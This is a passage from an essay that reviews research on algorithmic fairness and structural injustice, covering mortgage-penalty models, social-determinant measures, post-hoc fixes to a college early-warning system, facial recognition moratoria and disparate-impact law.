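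The experiment shows that a metric can steer people towards a bad option, but it does not show that structural critics would help them choose a good one. Fazelpour and Lipton's alternative requires knowing what causes an injustice and what an intervention would do over time, and they expect the judgements involved to need human thought for the foreseeable future. They also call metrics useful for finding disparities that need investigation, so they and the defenders of metrics disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

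### Distributive justice and the meaning of "structural"

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, make a bolder claim for metrics, which is that group metrics already test for structural injustice. Theories of distributive justice usually set out what each individual should get. Real systems always miss that ideal, so one should also ask whether the misses fall more heavily on some groups. If U is the benefit that a person receives and a and b are two groups, a simple test is whether the average benefits match:

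E(U | a) = E(U | b)

They illustrate this with a biased teacher. Suppose that 100 students all deserve a B, worth 3 points. The teacher gives a B to the 95 students in one group and a C, worth 2 points, to the five in the other. The variance of the grades is only 0.0475, so the class looks almost equal, but comparing the group averages, 3 and 2, reveals the bias.

The right test depends on the theory of justice. If patients need one whole pill to recover, average doses are misleading, and the test should compare the share of each group that received at least a whole pill. This helps someone who has to choose between metrics, and structural critics rarely provide such guidance.

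But the teacher example works because everyone already knows what the students deserve. In their loan example, Hertweck and her co-authors treat applicants who can repay as equally deserving. A lender could pass that test while turning away most of a group that earlier lenders had kept poor. Hertweck and her colleagues "strongly agree" with Kasirzadeh that meeting a statistical criterion does not prove justice, and they say they use "structural injustice" only for what a system's own data can reveal. That is much narrower than the meaning Hoffmann and Kasirzadeh take from Young, so the defence leaves their criticism largely unanswered.

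### What computing can do for larger reforms

Of Hoffmann's critics, Abebe and colleagues engage with her work most directly, and they mostly agree with her. They call discrimination law "an incomplete mechanism" for repairing historic injustice and cite her for the point that work on computational fairness "inherits these limitations". But they argue that computing research can still support deeper change by measuring a problem, showing what technology cannot do, forcing people to state their goals precisely, or drawing public attention to a long-standing injustice through its appearance in a new technology.

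Stating goals precisely can expose a political choice. Suppose a single subsidy could cut one household's risk of eviction from 90% to 80%, or another's from 50% to 10%. An agency that wants the fewest evictions should help the second household, because that lowers the expected number from 1.4 to 1.0, while helping the first lowers it only to 1.3. An agency that wants to protect whoever is worst off should help the first. Abebe and colleagues cite a proof that two such reasonable goals can produce exactly opposite orders of priority. Officials who promise only to "help families in need" may choose between these goals without noticing.

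Abebe and colleagues acknowledge the risks, citing the surveillance scholar Kevin Haggerty's observation that opponents of CCTV who kept pointing out that it didn't work seemed to help drive the development of more capable systems. They also concede that for mass incarceration and homelessness, people already know the scale of the problem and lack the will or consensus to deal with it, so more measurement is unlikely to help much.

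### Declining to build

Refusing to build or sell a system is also an action, so a critic who recommends it is giving guidance. The withdrawals from facial recognition that Hoffmann noted in 2020 show how such a refusal can turn out. Amazon made a more cautious promise than IBM, suspending police use of its Rekognition software for one year. Fortune (2020) quoted the company's hope that this "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules".

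Congress did not do so within the year, and Amazon removed the time limit, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*. In 2024 the company said it had kept its word. A former employee, Charles Forrest, claimed in a British lawsuit that it had sold Rekognition services to UK police, Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reported.

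The promise covered police forces but not armies. In November 2026 *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military had run 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians through Rekognition. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* dates the upload to early 2024, citing leaked documents, and notes that the documents do not establish that the software determined any particular arrest. Amazon's cloud division said it could not see what its customers were doing. *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* (Saunders, 2026) reports that a group of Amazon workers has petitioned the company to stop such sales.

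One seller's refusal also leaves police free to buy elsewhere. Mills (2026) reports in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* that the American Civil Liberties Union filed two lawsuits in 2026 over wrongful arrests that followed false matches. Members of Congress reintroduced the bill in September. It would bar federal agencies from acquiring facial recognition systems and tie some state grants to similar bans. The advice not to sell these systems is clear, but Amazon's record suggests that it needs to be backed by law.

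### Do small fixes prevent bigger ones?

Structural critics often also distrust small improvements because they may take the place of large ones. Abebe and colleagues give the example of a university that equalizes its admission offers across groups while nobody improves the high schools in poor neighbourhoods. If such substitution is common, an official should sometimes reject a change that would help people now. Narayanan notes that many scholars "assert or imply" that incremental improvements can forestall deeper reforms, but he thinks the claim is "hard to test empirically".

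The evidence from known cases is mixed. Vendors of hiring software got good publicity from bias audits and avoided questions about whether their products worked. Microsoft and IBM made their facial recognition systems more accurate after *Gender Shades*, and two years later both pulled back from the technology further than the study had asked. But they did so amid protests over the killing of George Floyd, so nobody can tell whether the earlier improvements delayed the withdrawals, hastened them or made no difference.

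A proper test would compare similar cities or companies that did and did not adopt a small fix, and follow them for years. Even then, the results might be unclear, because organisations that adopt fixes probably already differ from the rest and deep reforms are rare. Until there is better evidence, an official who rejects a small fix for fear of losing a larger reform is accepting a known harm to avoid a harm that is only speculative.

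### Legal leverage

The fairness frame also has legal support. Narayanan lists "legal hooks" among the reasons for its appeal, and says the few successes he found depended on public scrutiny and, where necessary, lawsuits or the threat of them. The most useful doctrine for hiring algorithms is disparate impact. A practice that disproportionately screens out one group can be illegal under this doctrine, even without discriminatory intent, unless the employer can justify the practice. A plaintiff doesn't need to identify a blameworthy individual, so the doctrine addresses part of Freeman's criticism of antidiscrimination law.

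This leverage weakened in April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", directing federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing disparate-impact liability. The order could not repeal the doctrine in employment law, because Congress wrote it into statute in 1991. Rejected applicants can therefore still sue. Civil rights groups are also looking to the states. *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026) includes an essay by Damon Hewitt on why state law is critical to holding technology companies accountable.

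Lawyers also disagree about how far engineers may go in correcting a disparity. Narayanan recalls a warning by Barocas in 2017 that many fairness efforts might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people saw them that way. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues instead that many such changes merely remove arbitrary obstacles, and so do not have to meet the strict legal tests for affirmative action.

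People would therefore lose less by abandoning the frame now than when Hoffmann wrote in 2019, but they would still lose something. An applicant whom a hiring program has wrongly rejected can bring a disparate-impact claim, even if it is slow and uncertain, but she cannot sue anyone for structural injustice. Hoffmann does not ask anyone to abandon the frame, so this objection applies more strongly to proposals to replace fairness altogether, such as Davis and Williams's algorithmic reparation, which Green thinks American law would generally obstruct.

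## Attempts to turn structural critique into models, measurements and policy

Green hopes to avoid the legal obstacles to algorithmic reparation by changing what happens before and after the algorithm's decision. He takes this approach, which he calls "substantive algorithmic fairness", from theorists of equality, including the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholars Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin. They had studied dilemmas in which treating everyone alike preserves old inequalities, but giving disadvantaged people special treatment can stigmatise them. On Green's reading, such a dilemma looks inescapable only to someone who assumes the surrounding institutions can't change.

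Green's main example is pretrial detention. A risk program that never made a mistake would satisfy both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's. But if it were used on two groups of 1,000 defendants, and half of the first group and a fifth of the second would reoffend, a court that detained everyone it flagged would jail 500 people from the first group and 200 from the second. Green attributes the higher rate of reoffending among Black defendants to social conditions that discrimination created. He concludes that even a perfect program would punish people for having lived under those conditions.

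He therefore asks reformers to check first whether the disparity in the data reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If the answer to both is no, ordinary fairness metrics will do. Otherwise reformers should look for structural interventions, which change the conditions around a decision, or the consequences that follow from it, instead of the algorithm. Governments could weaken the link between race and risk by extending access to housing, education and welfare, all of which reduce crime. They could also weaken the link between risk and punishment, as several jurisdictions did when they stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. Reoffending did not rise in those places. Green would have reformers choose a reform before asking whether software could help with it, for instance by speeding up the expungement of old criminal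 records.

This gives an official a reason to detain fewer people, but Green admits that he offers no "precise roadmap". He counts this as a strength, since the reforms people can achieve differ from place to place. That makes sense for a county court, which can change its detention policy but can't build housing, but it is less help to a state legislature that could do either and has money for only one. Much also depends on how people answer the opening questions, and Green concedes that defenders of conventional metrics tend to answer no to both. He wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant say in the answers, but that leaves open what evidence should count.

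### A model of mortgage penalties

Zhang (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, worked with Anette Hosoi, also at MIT, to express Green's idea mathematically. In their model, a lender approves every applicant whose probability of paying on time, p, reaches some threshold. Paying on time makes a borrower a safer prospect, and paying late makes them a riskier one. On average, ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, an approved borrower's p changes by

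k[p − c(1 − p)]

where k scales the change and c is the severity of the penalty for late payment. Applicants whom the lender refuses stay where they are.

If k is 0.05 and c is 3, a borrower with p = 0.9 can expect to gain 0.03 and a borrower with p = 0.6 can expect to lose 0.03, so the gap between them grows from 0.30 to 0.36. If the penalty c falls to 1, both can expect to gain, by 0.04 and 0.01 respectively, but the gap still grows to 0.33. In general, the gap grows by k(1 + c) times its current size, so a milder penalty slows the growth but doesn't reverse it. The gap can close only once the stronger borrower's p is close to 1 and has little room to rise.

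Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem. With c = 3, the lender could refuse the weaker borrower, who would stay at 0.6 while the stronger one moved to 0.93. It could also refuse both, which would keep the gap at 0.30 but deny the stronger borrower a gain without helping the weaker one. Zhang and Hosoi prove more generally that no common threshold lets a disadvantaged group's average rise by more than an advantaged group's. They assume that the share of the advantaged group above any given level of p is at least as large as the disadvantaged group's share, and that nobody reaches 0 or 1 in the next round. They also prove that, without outside help, borrowers eventually either become certain to pay or fall below the threshold and stay there.

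The lender in this model applies one rule to everyone, so nobody discriminates, and Zhang and Hosoi cite Hoffmann for the point that such harm needs no bad actor. They then compare changing only the threshold with cutting c for everyone, or cutting it twice as far for the disadvantaged group alone. The best choice depends on how a policymaker weighs equality between the groups against total benefit. In the simulations, the targeted cut more often suited policymakers who cared most about total benefit than those who cared most about equality, because a threshold can produce equality by holding the better-off group back. The formula in the paper puts each group's change inside absolute-value bars, which would score a loss as highly as a gain. If this is more than a misprint, it distorts the comparison.

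To try the model on real loans, Zhang and Hosoi had to combine two datasets, because the federal record of mortgage applications omits late payments and the records of Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages, omit race. They fitted a simple statistical model to Fannie Mae loans from Massachusetts in the first half of 2017, using four features, including the size of the loan and the borrower's ratio of debt to income. They then used this statistical model to estimate the risk of late payment for Black and white people who applied for mortgages in the state in 2021. The estimates met the main condition of their theorem.

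Over 20 simulated rounds, the choice of policy made little difference when c was below 1, because both groups approached certain repayment anyway. When c was above 1 and policymakers could cut it substantially, cutting it for everyone was the best policy. The result for small cuts is unclear. The paper calls the threshold-only policy best for people who favour equality, but describes it as lowering c for one group, which is a different policy.

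The simulation is too rough to guide a bank. It reassesses every household every round, which real lenders don't do, and applicants lose nothing when they are refused, although owning a home is one of the main ways Americans build wealth. The algebra is more useful because it highlights the penalty, which policymakers can change. Zhang and Hosoi suggest making forbearance (a pause in payments) more widely available in a crisis and softening the effect of one late payment on a credit score. They think the model may suit renters better than mortgage holders, since a single missed rent payment is much more likely to lead to an eviction filing.

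### Measuring the surroundings

Tang and colleagues want researchers to measure structural injustice through social determinants. A social determinant describes a setting that many people share, such as a neighbourhood or a school system, and varies largely because of social forces such as public investment. If it is an average over a group of people, the group's boundaries must not depend on their characteristics. School funding per pupil in a zip code qualifies, but an applicant's race does not, because it describes an individual. The zip code itself does not qualify either, because it is just a label, and a government can improve the schools in an area but "cannot improve a zip code".

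Under this definition, the racial makeup of a zip code counts as a social determinant, but the racial makeup of a redlined district does not, because officials drew those districts by race. Tang and colleagues class it as a stand-in for race instead. The definition therefore excludes one of the clearest cases of an institution sorting people by race and attaching a value to the result, which is what Hoffmann wanted researchers to study.

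Their model of college admissions is a mathematical proof and uses no student data. Applicants from an underrepresented minority live disproportionately in the poorer of two regions. Scores tend to be higher in the richer region but don't differ by race within a region. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority and the college reserves 30 of its 100 places for them. It admits 15% of minority applicants and 8.75% of everyone else, and in the model these rates are the same in both regions. A non-minority applicant from the poor region must therefore be in the top 8.75% there, while a minority applicant from the rich region need only be in the top 15% there.

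Which applicant needs the higher score depends on how unequal the regions are. If 12% of students in the rich region do as well as the poor region's top 8.75%, the poor region's applicant needs the higher score, but if 20% do, the rich region's applicant needs it. Tang and colleagues call this a paradox, because the quota becomes more likely to disadvantage poor non-minority applicants as the regions become more equal.

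The paradox depends on the college admitting the same share of each group from both regions, which takes a separate cutoff for each region. With one cutoff per group, the college would always ask at least as much of the poor non-minority applicant as of the rich minority one, however unequal the regions were, so the paradox would disappear, though the objection to the quota would remain. The policy is also no longer in use, since the Supreme Court ruled against strict racial quotas in 1978. Tang and colleagues' analysis of plans like the one in Texas is more relevant today. The Texas plan guarantees university places to the top tenth of each high school class, and they show that such plans move places from rich areas to poor ones without considering race.

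Their census study compares African American women in different parts of California. Median annual income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived. Race and sex together clearly don't determine a woman's circumstances, but the income differences were to be expected because the index ranks areas by socio-economic disadvantage.

The breast cancer study is more informative because it found a difference that a comparison by race and sex would have missed. Tang and colleagues examined about 54,000 screening mammograms from some 45,000 patients of OSF HealthCare, an American hospital system, between 2012 and 2022. White women in poor areas had their first screening more than three years later on average than white women in rich areas (nearly five by the median), although the same guideline applied to both.

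Tang and colleagues then simulated 10,000 screenings in a poor region. Early detections rose by about 7%, from 1,367 with that region's usual ages at first screening to 1,461 with the rich region's ages. Some rise was almost inevitable, because the simulation counts any first screening at or before the onset of cancer as early detection and assumes regular screening afterwards. They make no causal claim about what delays screening for women in poor areas, so a clinic would still have to find out whether the problem was transport, cost or something else.

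Tang and colleagues want to find out what causes the differences between neighbourhoods. Engineers could treat neighbourhood deprivation as one more protected attribute, like race, and train a predictor to perform equally well across areas, but Tang and colleagues argue that this would help the predictor cope with the differences without explaining them. They also respond to the objection that causal models tracing the effect of race on education already include the effect of neighbourhoods. Such models, they say, estimate what would happen if a person's race were different, which does not help a government that could change a school's budget.

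Their reply about causal models is the stronger one. The other is hard to reconcile with their own proposal for "Social Determinant Parity", which would compare outcomes across areas much as demographic parity compares them across groups. They also warn that a company could use a deprivation index as a legal substitute for race, and they would generally keep such measures out of decisions about individuals.

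### Fixing a system that belongs to someone else

Public institutions often buy software they can neither inspect nor alter. *Fairness Theatre* examines what a college in this position can do about an early warning system, which predicts whether new students will complete their programmes so that advisers can help those at risk. The researchers built a stand-in system from 168,550 student records at an Ontario college. They then adapted six published methods for adjusting predictions after the fact and tested them on 42,138 records they had held back.

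One method almost equalised the rates at which the system correctly identified successful men and women, but it did so by predicting success for more than 90% of students. Among students who went on to struggle, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men, and no adviser would have seen those students' names. Another method brought predicted success close to 50% for every group, which meant flagging about half of all students, when advisers could realistically handle between 8% and 25%.

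The researchers had set up two of the methods to favour the smallest group, assuming it would be the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. One of the methods raised the international figure to 96% and left the domestic figure unchanged. It is debatable whether this helped international students, since a student whom the system wrongly expects to succeed is not offered help. When the researchers instead favoured the group with the lowest predicted success, one method nearly halved the gap but missed more struggling domestic students, and the other changed nothing.

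They use "fairness theatre" for adjustments that make the figures on a dashboard converge while the errors affecting students persist or get worse. This is close to Hoffmann's suspicion of inclusion campaigns, although they don't cite her. They tested a stand-in for one college's system and did not observe how advisers or students responded. They have good evidence that these fixes could mislead a college, but no evidence that a college has used them to look good. They recommend contracts with regular audits and rights to retrain the model, student boards with authority over fairness criteria, and budgets that match the number of students flagged. A college could ask for most of this in its next vendor negotiation, though small colleges have little bargaining power.

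### Public support

Reforms that favour disadvantaged groups also need public acceptance. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments with 1,193 US residents, of whom 598 read about hiring and 595 about bail. Each participant read about an algorithm that treated groups equally, favoured historically marginalised groups ("affirmative") or favoured historically privileged ones ("discriminatory"), or about an algorithm whose treatment of groups was not described. They then rated how fair and objective it was, and how much they trusted and supported it.

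Participants preferred equal treatment to either kind of favouritism in both settings. In hiring they rated the affirmative algorithm above the discriminatory one, but for bail they rated the two about equally badly. More liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative hiring algorithm more. For bail the clear division was by race, with white participants rating the affirmative algorithm lower than others did. Some participants first read an explanation of historical injustice in hiring or bail, which made no detectable difference to their ratings.

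This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that explaining the social context will win people over, although reading two paragraphs on a screen is a weak test of that. The sample was two-thirds white and leaned slightly liberal. More importantly, the affirmative algorithm openly preferred one of two similar people because of their group. It resembles algorithmic reparation much more than reforms that apply to everyone, such as milder late-payment penalties or less pretrial detention. Lima and colleagues did not ask about such reforms, which may well be easier to win support for.

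### What gets lost

This work shares parts of Hoffmann's argument. Inequality grows in the mortgage model without a culprit, and the proposed remedies involve penalties, neighbourhoods and contracts as well as code. But the models largely leave out her questions about how categories and advantage arise. Zhang and Hosoi explain how an advantaged group's lead grows, but they take the initial lead as given. Tang and colleagues define a sensitive attribute, such as race, as "an intrinsic attribute of the individual", which is close to the view that Hanna and colleagues wrote their paper to oppose.

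The calculations also largely leave out dignity. Green wants to reduce "dignitary and material disparities", but no calculation accounts for how a capable student feels when she learns that her college expects her to fail. *Fairness Theatre* mentions this stigma without being able to measure it. It is also the only one of these papers to examine how a fairness exercise might make an institution look better than it is, which was the main worry in *Terms of inclusion*.

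These omissions may be acceptable in exchange for usable results. A legislator can soften late-payment penalties without a theory of how racial categories arose, and the borrower at 0.6 will still benefit. Hoffmann herself allowed that such help has a place. A less generous reading is that researchers have repeated the narrowing she criticised, with deprivation scores in place of race and gender. A bank could adopt Social Determinant Parity, report equal approval rates across neighbourhoods and advertise this as its answer to structural injustice without any change in the conditions of those neighbourhoods.

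The generous reading fits best when a model is used to argue for changing something outside the software, such as a penalty or a screening programme. People can then judge the change by whether it helps. The other reading fits when an institution uses the measure to certify its own system, because people then stop discussing whatever the measure omits. Even in the better case, the method favours reforms that can be expressed in equations. Zhang and Hosoi acknowledge that they could not model a restructuring of debt markets as a whole. A policymaker comparing proposals would have a graph for forbearance but nothing for the larger reform, and might wrongly take that as a reason to prefer forbearance.
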